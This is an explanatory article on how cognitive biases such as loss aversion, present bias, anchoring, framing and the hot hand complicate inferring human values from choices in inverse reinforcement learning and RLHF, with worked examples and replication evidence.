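# Cognitive biases and the learning of human values

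## Choices, preferences and biases

A cognitive bias is a tendency for judgements or choices to depart from a stated standard of rationality in a predictable direction. Psychologists have studied these biases since the early 1970s. Computer scientists began studying them later, because many machine-learning systems infer what people want from what they choose. A recommendation feed uses clicks, for instance, and chatbot developers rely on people's ratings of the chatbot's answers. When a bias has influenced a choice, the system can infer the wrong preference.

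Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate the problem with someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program could predict this person's behaviour well and still miss what the person values. Such people are common. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, report that of the 28.8 million adults who smoked in the United States in 2022, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. A forecast that every smoker will carry on would therefore be right about nine times in ten. The inference that every smoker wants to carry on would contradict what two thirds of them told the survey. (Survey answers are imperfect evidence too: VanFrank and colleagues warn that some respondents may have given the answer that sounds respectable.)

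### Ideal rationality

A choice counts as biased only relative to some account of what an unbiased choice would be. The usual account is ideal rationality, which sets requirements for belief, choice under uncertainty, and choice over time.

An ideally rational person holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a walker thinks a noodle shop is equally likely to be open or closed. The lights are on 90% of the time when the shop is open and 30% of the time when it is closed. If the walker sees the lights on, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for open and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for closed, so the probability that the shop is open rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

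Given those beliefs, the person maximises expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding up the results, and taking the action with the largest total. If noodles are worth 10 to the walker, a locked door 0 and a guaranteed doughnut nearby 6, then the noodle shop has an expected value of 7.5 and the walker should press on. Before the lights came into view, the shop's expected value was 5, so the doughnut was the better choice.

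To be consistent over time, a person must discount a reward by the same factor, γ, for each day of delay. Choosing between 100 dollars now and 110 dollars tomorrow then means comparing 100 with 110γ. Delaying both payments by thirty days multiplies both values by γ³⁰, so the ranking cannot change. People, however, do reverse their preferences as the payments get closer. Evans and colleagues describe someone who takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars after 31 days to 100 after 30, and then switches to the 100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Hyperbolic discounting, one formula that produces this reversal, divides a reward d days away by 1 + d. Tomorrow's 110 dollars is then worth 55 today, less than 100 in hand, while 110 dollars after 31 days is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44, slightly more than the 100/31 ≈ 3.23 for 100 dollars after 30.

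In this example, only the reversal violates ideal rationality. Someone who always takes the earlier 100 dollars is impatient, but ideal rationality permits impatience, just as it permits a taste for cigarettes. It governs how beliefs, values and choices fit together but doesn't restrict which values a person holds.

Perfect rationality is also only one standard for judging choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* surveys accounts of effective behaviour that drop its assumptions. A shortcut that violates Bayes' rule may look sensible once the time spent thinking is taken into account. The lecture text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the model of perfect rationality can be used as an ideal to which people might aspire or as a description of how they actually choose. A system that learns values from behaviour needs a description, and economists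 and psychologists widely accept that the model is not an exact one.

### Bias and noise

Noise is random variation in choice that has no consistent direction and averages out over many choices. For example, a lunch might be worth exactly 10 dollars to each of two people. One bids carelessly, offering 9, 12, 8 and 11 dollars on four days, which averages 10. The other has just seen a list of low prices and offers 6, 8, 7 and 7, which averages 7. If single bids scatter by about 2 dollars, the average of 100 bids scatters by about 20 cents and the average of 10,000 by about 2 cents. With more data, an observer's estimate therefore gets ever closer to the true value of 10 dollars for the careless bidder, but to 7 dollars for the other.

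When people choose between options, random errors still leave them choosing the preferred option more often in the long run, but a bias can make them consistently favor another. Evans and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of treating every departure from optimal choice as "random noise", because if a bias repeatedly keeps someone from taking a preferred option, the natural conclusion from the data is that the person does not prefer it.

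### Reward functions, policies and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define terms that separate a person's values from their biases. A reward function R assigns a number to each outcome or action and represents what the person values. A policy π fully describes what the person does in each situation. The planner p is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases.

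Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker pleasure worth 1 now and does harm worth 3 later. A planner that gave later harm its full weight would reject the cigarette. This smoker's planner gives later harm only a quarter of its weight, so the harm counts as 0.75, less than the pleasure, and the policy is to smoke. An observer sees only the policy, which would be the same for someone with a flawless planner who rated the harm at only 0.75.

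In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system finds a policy that earns high reward by trial and error. It needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

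A system can also be trained to copy behaviour directly, without a reward function. This works when data is plentiful and new situations resemble old ones, but the system copies the person's mistakes too and has little basis for choosing what to do in unfamiliar settings. A reward function can carry over to a new environment, and a system that optimises it may do better than the person it learned from. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) write that the largest published application of reward learning they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

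Many IRL methods carry out the inference by Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is the algorithm's starting belief about what the person might value. The term before it is the probability that a person with those values would make this choice, so it describes a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that the calculation cannot begin without one. Every method of this kind therefore contains some theory of how people choose, even if its designers did not think of it as psychology.

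### The Boltzmann model

The theory that designers most often put there is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a general form. For an option c with reward r(c),

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have taken. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows very large the person always picks the best. When the options unfold over time, the long-run value of each action takes the place of its immediate reward.

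With two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β · r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A is better than B by 1 and β = 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the person picks A with probability 1/1.37, or 73%. Raising the gap to 3 increases this to 95%, and so does raising β to 3 instead, because the formula depends only on the product of the two. In this model, we therefore cannot tell from comparisons whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

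The formula also determines how fast an algorithm learns. If the algorithm starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1, with β = 1 in both, each observed choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(1), about 2.7. One choice raises the probability that A is better to 73%, and five in a row raise it to 99.3%. If A is lighting a cigarette and B is declining it, the algorithm is almost certain after five cigarettes that the smoker prefers to smoke.

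Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from the idea of a person who settles for good enough. Suppose we know only that this person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The formula is the most random pattern of choice that fits this description, and a wider margin means a lower β.

Economists used choices as evidence of preference long before machine learning researchers did. Under the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, a buyer who picks one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the bundle they picked. According to *Revealed Preference Dimension via Matrix Sign Rank* (2018), Samuelson originally wanted to test whether a person's behaviour fits the model, since contradictory choices would show the model to be wrong.

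Daniel McFadden in 1973 and John Rust in 1987 then accounted for choices that look random. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person always takes the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that makes it best, such as a passing mood. If the unseen part follows a particular probability distribution (the Gumbel), the observed choices fit the Boltzmann pattern exactly, and a higher β means that the unseen part matters less. In the case above, where the person takes B 27% of the time, an economist using these models would count no mistakes, because B really was the better option each time it was chosen. A roboticist using the same formula would usually count every choice of B as an error. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, so the data cannot show which is right.

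### Comparisons and language models

The two-option formula is the usual model behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in training language models. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The most common reward model, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is the formula above with β set to 1. Training penalises the reward model by −log P(chosen over rejected). The penalty is 0.31 if the rater's chosen answer scores one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Over many comparisons, the scores move towards the raters' preferences, regardless of the reasons for those preferences.

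Christiano and colleagues used the same formula in the work that brought the method to deep learning. Their raters watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. The formula implies that the chance of error approaches zero as the gap in value grows, but raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. The team therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the probability of picking the better clip at 95%. This is a sensible allowance for random error, but it doesn't correct for raters who consistently err in the same direction.

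The assumption extends well beyond explicit ratings. Jeon and colleagues show that many other kinds of behaviour fit the same formula once one specifies what else the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the act is a choice between the robot stopping and carrying on. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside has chosen one correction from all the possible ones. In each case, the accuracy of any inference about what the person values depends on the assumed link between people's values and their behaviour.

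### What should a learner assume about the planner?

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, find it remarkable that standard methods still assume nearly optimal choice despite more than half a century of contrary evidence from cognitive science. Part of their explanation is that expected utility theory supports algorithms that scale to large problems and make predictions about new situations, while until recently there was no equally general theory of how people fall short of it. A designer who dropped the assumption of near-optimality had to assume some specific way that people go wrong, and a false assumption there can also do damage. Tuning β to the person is easier, but in the simulations of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) it could not always capture a systematic bias.

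In an interview with Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Owain Evans described a person who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a last-minute invitation to a party. This could be a bias, or the person could value living for the moment. A learning system that observes the behavior could infer either a weak will or a love of parties, depending on what it assumes about how the person plans. Choosing that assumption is the central problem in learning values from people who make mistakes.

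## Which biases have been measured and how well the findings hold

Designers who want to replace the assumption of near-optimal choice with a more realistic one can draw on about fifty years of experiments, but the findings vary in quality. Some biases appear in almost every country where psychologists have tested for them. Others change in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the participants and the questions. Much of the evidence for one famous bias, the hot hand fallacy, came from a statistical error by the researchers who reported it.

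### Choices under risk

Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people choose between gambles. Kahneman and Tversky developed it in *Prospect Theory* (1979) from the answers students and university staff gave to hypothetical questions. One question offered a choice between a 50% chance of 1,000 Israeli pounds and 450 pounds for sure, when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. The answers formed patterns that no one maximising expected utility could produce.

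Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Most managers (68%) chose the sure payment. In the second problem, both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, and the other payments stayed the same. This time, 77% chose the option with a chance of $75,000. The change took the same $25,000 from both options in the same circumstances, so it could not affect which had the higher expected utility. Yet 53% of the managers chose the sure payment in the first problem and the chance of $75,000 in the second.

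Prospect theory explains such choices with two changes to expected utility. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and they weight outcomes by distorted probabilities. The value of a gain or loss of x dollars is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^0.88 for losses, with λ = 2.25

The exponent below 1 means that each further dollar matters less than the one before. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion, and at 2.25 a loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weight on an outcome with probability p is

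w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of winning then counts as 5.5%, and a 90% chance as only 71%. (For gambles with several gains or several losses, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount.) All of these numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts.

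A coin toss that wins $100 or loses $50 is worth $25 on average. Under the formula, the gain has a value of 57.5 and a weight of 0.421, which contributes 24.2. The loss has a value of −70.35 and a weight of 0.454, which contributes −31.9. The total is −7.7, so the formula predicts that a person will refuse the bet. It predicts acceptance only if the prize is at least about $137. But when the students whose choices produced the formula were asked what prize would balance a $50 loss, their median answer was $101, so the formula is only an approximation even for them.

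The same experiment showed a fourfold pattern. The table gives the median sure amount that the students considered equal in value to each gamble, with the gamble's average payoff in brackets.

| Gamble | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | $14 ($5) | $78 ($95) |
| Lose $100 | −$8 (−$5) | −$84 (−$95) |

People overvalue long shots, as lottery players do, and would pay extra to remove a small risk, as insurance buyers do. They are cautious about likely gains but gamble to avoid likely losses. Of the 25 students tested, 22 showed all four tendencies. Their answers were also noisy. For gambles that came up again in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of valuations averaged only 0.55.

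The 1979 findings have largely held up in a large replication. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. In the pooled data, 94% of the questions replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions on which the theory rests, but most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the switch from caution over gains to risk-taking over losses, which appeared in 73% of the tests across countries. Prospect theory could explain 91% of the choices in these comparisons, but expected utility could also explain almost half of those. Ruggeri and colleagues caution that their results do not settle the criticisms of loss aversion, now the most contested part of the theory.

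### The dispute over loss aversion

Most published estimates support the textbook claim that losses count about twice as much as gains. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955 (95% interval 1.820 to 2.102). Critics argue that the gambles offered in many experiments may themselves produce the loss aversion.

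Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested this idea by asking people to accept or reject a series of 50–50 gambles. Each person saw gains up to either $20 or $40 and losses up to either $20 or $40. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate λ, the ratio of how strongly each person responded to the size of the loss to how strongly they responded to the size of the gain. The model included a separate term for any general tendency to accept or reject gambles. The table gives the median λ in each condition of two online experiments and one laboratory experiment. In the laboratory, participants played one randomly chosen gamble for a tenth of the stakes if they had accepted it.

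| Largest gain | Largest loss | First online | Second online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| $20 | $20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | not tested |
| $40 | $40 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| $20 | $40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Loss aversion was strong only when the possible gains ranged higher than the possible losses, a design that earlier researchers had often used. In a further experiment, λ rose to 2.28 with gains up to $60 and losses up to $20. Swapping the ranges lowered it to 1.01, although Walasek and Stewart had predicted a value below 1.

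André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, objected that the groups had faced different gambles, so their values of λ were not comparable. When they estimated λ only from the gambles that every group had seen, the differences disappeared. Walasek and Stewart conceded the point about λ in their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, but showed that the groups had still accepted those shared gambles at very different rates, depending on what they had seen earlier in the session.

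The reply also reports a result that is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to measure a person's loss aversion and reuse the estimate. The researchers randomly split a large set of risky choices from another study into two halves, estimated each person's λ from each half, and compared the rankings. A person's place in the first ranking did not predict their place in the second. People who looked typical in one half could be among the most or the least loss averse in the other.

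Decades of experiments on students may also have exaggerated how widespread loss aversion is, since *Looming Large or Seeming Small* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) found it more common among people with high scores for cognitive ability. The team surveyed 3,000 people in representative samples of the United States and paid them according to their choices. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they would accept gambles with a possible loss even when the average payoff was negative. In the simplest test, 60% of one sample took a coin toss that won $10 or lost $12, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. The team also surveyed economists, who guessed the students' figure almost exactly but expected 30% for the public too. The public was not keen on gambles in general, since only 39% preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a certain $5.90.

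The remaining evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers five studies by Zeif and Yechiam with 2,001 participants. They found no loss aversion for small sums when the gains and losses were symmetrical. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports loss aversion at both low and high stakes, but with λ between 1.25 and 1.45. Brown and colleagues found that few of the study features they recorded made much difference to the estimates, which is evidence against the idea that loss aversion is purely a product of experimental design. Chapman and colleagues found that their estimates of λ were as stable over six months as their estimates of risk aversion, but repeating one procedure with the same people is an easier test than applying λ to a different set of gambles. Many people seem to be loss averse in many settings,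 but 2.25 seems a poor guess for the λ of a person about whom nothing else is known.

### Choices over time

More than one formula fits the person who switches from the later $110 to the earlier $100 as the payments approach. The general form of hyperbolic discounting divides a payment by 1 + kd instead of 1 + d, and a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, the person switches nine days before the $100 is due, when the payments are worth 100/10 and 110/11, which both equal 10.

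Economists more often use a simpler present-bias form, which David Laibson made popular in 1997. It counts immediate rewards in full and multiplies everything later by an extra factor b as well as by the ordinary discount factor γ for each day of delay:

total value = u₀ + b · (γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the value of what happens today, u₁ of what happens tomorrow, and so on. Over a day or two, γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Tomorrow's $110 is then worth 110b today, and the person takes the $100 if b is below about 0.91. When both payments lie in the future, b multiplies both and doesn't affect the choice, so the person prefers the $110 until the day the $100 becomes available. An observer who sees choices at several delays could therefore tell the two formulas apart.

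Estimates of b depend heavily on the reward. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked students to divide money and tedious computer tasks between earlier and later dates, and later let them revise their division of the tasks. The researchers estimated b at about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for work. At 0.97 the person in the example would wait for the $110, while at 0.89 they would take the $100. Money may be a poor test because people rarely spend it the moment they receive it. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles and also found present bias on average, with b between 0.95 and 0.97. However, results varied widely between studies, and there was some sign that researchers had selectively reported the stronger ones.

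The broader pattern also appears outside rich countries. Ruggeri's later project, *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), tested 13,629 people in 61 countries for five departures from consistent discounting and found them at similar rates across this very diverse sample.

### Anchors and the Linda problem

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgement. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as if it were a price. The students said whether they would buy various products at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for each. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet almost all of the students offered more for the keyboard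 than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. The anchor changed the general level of their prices but mostly preserved the ranking, so a system that learned only the ranking would have avoided most of the bias.

Anchoring in factual estimates is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. Many Labs, a 2014 project in which Klein and colleagues repeated 13 findings across 36 samples, included four anchoring questions about facts such as the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest. All four replicated, with larger effects than in the original study. The evidence for anchoring in the prices people put on things is less settled, though it is more relevant to a system that learns what people want. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) reused the procedure of Ariely and colleagues and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for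 lotteries.

In the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as single, outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so that option cannot be more likely. The result is easy to reproduce with the original wording but is sensitive to changes in it. Fiedler (1988) cut the error rate sharply by asking how many out of 100 people like Linda would fit each description. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) found that this kind of wording does not always remove the error. Some people may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, so a system that treated the original answers as people's real beliefs about Linda could be wrong about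 what they believe.

### Prices, choices and wording

Some biases arise from how people are asked about their preferences. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet when they had to pick one, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when they valued each separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A system that learned from these participants' choices would rank the two bets in the opposite order from a system that learned from their prices.

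In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported that this preference reversal persisted under careful conditions with real money, though they had expected it to disappear. Tversky and Kahneman list preference reversals among the violations of expected utility that experimenters have found both with and without financial incentives.

Framing effects are changes in people's choices when the same options are described in different words. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Other participants read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody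 would die. The outcomes were the same, but 78% of this group chose the gamble. Many Labs reproduced the effect at roughly half its original size.

Framing can also change effort outside the laboratory. *Learning to win by fearing to lose* (2026) describes a field experiment in higher education that presented marks to some students as points to gain and to others as points to lose. The students who stood to lose points performed better throughout the semester and in final assessments, and the advantage did not fade. An observer who judged students' interest in the subject by their effort would have mistaken the effect of the marking scheme for greater interest among these students.

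### The hot hand

In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky studied the belief that basketball players who have just scored several times are more likely to score again. They asked 26 players at Cornell University to take about 100 shots each, from a distance at which they would score about half the time. The players hit 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that this "hot hand" was an illusion, and for three decades belief in it served as a standard example of seeing patterns in randomness.

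Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, found an error in the comparison. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and notes the result of every flip that comes straight after a head. Six of the eight possible sequences contain such a flip. The share of heads among the noted flips is 1 for HHH and THH, ½ for HHT, and 0 for HTH, HTT and THT. The six shares average 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. Each sequence counts equally in this average, although HHH has two noted flips and THH has one.

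The same happens with longer sequences and longer streaks. A player who took 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of going in, would on average appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three straight hits than after three straight misses. A small positive difference was therefore evidence for the hot hand. After correcting for each player's shooting percentage, Miller and Sanjurjo found that the average difference rose from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the professional league in 2015–16 was 12 percentage points better than the median one.

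It is still uncertain how common the hot hand is. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) re-examined the Cornell data with tests that account for the number of players. They found clear evidence of streaks in only one of the 26 players, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. They argue that all four controlled experiments they examined were too small to measure realistic streaks well. In *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) responded with further tests on four shooting experiments, one of which followed players over six months. They found strong evidence of the hot hand both across the experiments and within individual players.

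Data Colada, a blog about research methods in the behavioural sciences, separates the 1985 paper's claim that there is no hot hand, which has been refuted, from its claim that people overestimate it, which could still be true. Ritzwoller and Romano argue that nobody has yet measured beliefs and shooting in a way that allows a direct comparison. If engineers had built the textbook fallacy into a learning system, the system would have treated every fan's belief in streaks as a mistake, even though some of those beliefs were correct.

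### Direction, size and stability

Correcting for a bias requires knowing its direction and size, and whether both hold for new people and situations. Replications mostly test the direction. Ruggeri and colleagues, for example, counted a result as replicated if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as in 1979, even if the effect was much smaller. That is a sensible test of a psychological theory, but a learner that used the original effect sizes would overcorrect for most people.

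Correcting for loss aversion by the wrong amount can be worse than not correcting for it. Of the Americans offered the coin toss that won $10 or lost $12, 60% accepted. Leaving aside the curvature of v and the distortion of probabilities, a learner that assumes no loss aversion (λ = 1) values the toss at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −$1. It can explain their choice by a slight enjoyment of gambling, worth at least a dollar. A learner that assumes the textbook λ = 2.25 values the toss at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 12 = −$8.50, so it must infer a much stronger taste for gambling, which is less plausible.

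Stability is the hardest of the three to establish. If we estimated b from choices about money, we would underestimate how often people put off work. The effect of an anchor depends on a number that the learner may never have seen, and λ can change depending on which other gambles are listed. It is therefore safer to use published estimates as starting guesses, with wide margins and room for differences between people, than to build them into a system as constants.

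## Why people have these biases

A designer who knew what causes a bias could predict when it will appear and how strong it will be, and would depend less on published averages. Some researchers think people take shortcuts because exact calculation is beyond them or takes more effort than it is worth. Others blame experiments that present information in forms people's ancestors never encountered, and a few think evolution left people with badly designed minds. On some of these accounts, many biases are not mistakes, and a learning system that corrected for them would model the person less accurately.

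### Shortcuts for limited minds

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant to a decision, has stable preferences and can work out which action is best. Real people have limited knowledge, time and computing power. Simon called rational choice within those limits bounded rationality. He suggested that people often satisfice, which means they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that reaches that level.

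Satisficing can be the best available policy. Suppose flats range evenly in value from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes time and trouble equivalent to 2 points of value. Someone who has found a flat worth r can expect to gain (100 − r)²/200 from one more viewing. At r = 80 this gain is exactly 2, so the person should take the first flat worth at least 80. If the time and trouble are equivalent to 8 points, the cut-off falls to 60. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) cites a related proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing is optimal for certain decisions in which getting information takes time or other resources, provided the cut-off adapts to the problem.

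Tversky and Kahneman studied people's errors in judgment and argued in 1974 that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics, quick rules that usually work but sometimes cause serious, predictable errors. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman describes many of these heuristics as swapping a hard question for an easier one. When people read a description of a woman named Linda and judge how likely she is to be a feminist bank teller, they consider how much she resembles one. When they judge how dangerous flying is, they consider how easily crashes come to mind. This substitution explains why the errors tend in a particular direction. It is less useful for predicting behavior because, as Lieder and Griffiths complain, psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is hard to tell which one a person will use in a new situation.

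### Percentages and counts

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the so-called errors do not violate probability theory. His argument rests partly on a disputed view that probability describes how often something happens in a long series, and so does not apply to a single woman such as Linda. His experiments on how people weigh evidence have been more persuasive. They support ecological rationality, the view that a shortcut is rational if it suits the environment where people use it.

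In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) discuss a well-known problem about breast-cancer screening. In the problem, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.095), or 7.8%. When David Eddy gave a similar problem to 100 physicians, 95 of them estimated the chance at between 70% and 80%.

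Now suppose a doctor who has never seen a percentage has met 1,000 patients. Ten had the disease, and 8 of those had a certain symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. The chance that the next patient with the symptom has the disease is 8/(8 + 95), which is again 7.8%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies. They argue that human reasoning evolved to use information in this form, since people and animals gather it one case at a time. The doctor can also safely ignore how common the disease is, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it. Ignoring the base rate, which is often listed as a bias, is an error only when the information comes as percentages.

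To test this, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students in Salzburg. They counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. 16% of answers passed when the problems used percentages, and 46% passed when they used natural frequencies. In a shorter version that left less to calculate, 28% and 50% passed. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger difference among physicians. With conditional probabilities, 1 of 24 found the right answer, and with natural frequencies, 16 of 24 did.

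The effect is real, but later studies make the evolutionary explanation less convincing. When McDowell and Jacobs pooled the research in 2017, they found that 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, which still left about three quarters wrong. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, likewise found that differences in how people think predicted who solved the problems. An inborn ability to reason with counts should help nearly everyone, so these results fit better with the simpler idea that counts make it easier to see which group contains which and leave less arithmetic to do.

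Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and that judgements of frequency also show large biases. In an example they published in 1983, people estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but only about 5 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every word of the first kind is also one of the second. This is the same mistake people make in the Linda problem, but with counts. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, denied ever claiming that frequencies remove every illusion, and objected that Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics are so vague that they "explain everything and nothing".

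In 2009, Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton made another argument for ecological rationality, that a biased rule can be more accurate than an unbiased one when data is scarce. The average squared error of a forecast is its squared bias plus its variance. A crude rule that is off by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, has an error of 9 + 4 = 13. A sophisticated rule with no bias, but with a standard deviation of 5 because it fits noise in the data, has an error of 25. Gigerenzer later called the habit of seeing biases where there are none the "bias bias", and the first studies of the hot hand fit that description well.

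### Evolved caution and evolved clutter

Martie Haselton and David Buss (2000) proposed error management theory, which explains some biases by the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a walker hears a rustle that might be a snake. Jumping away for no reason does 1 unit of harm, and standing still next to a snake does 99. If the chance of a snake is p, jumping is better when 99p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1%. A walker who follows this rule will jump at many harmless rustles and still be doing the right thing. Haselton and Buss used the same logic to explain why men in their studies overestimated women's sexual interest. They argued that for male ancestors, a missed opportunity was more harmful than a rebuff.

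Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out a gap in this reasoning in 2010. A bite is so much worse than a needless jump that a walker who knows the chance of a snake is only 2% should still jump, so the cautious action requires no false belief. To explain why people would also overestimate the danger, the theory needs a further assumption, such as that the mind cannot keep its estimate of how likely a harm is separate from its estimate of how bad it would be.

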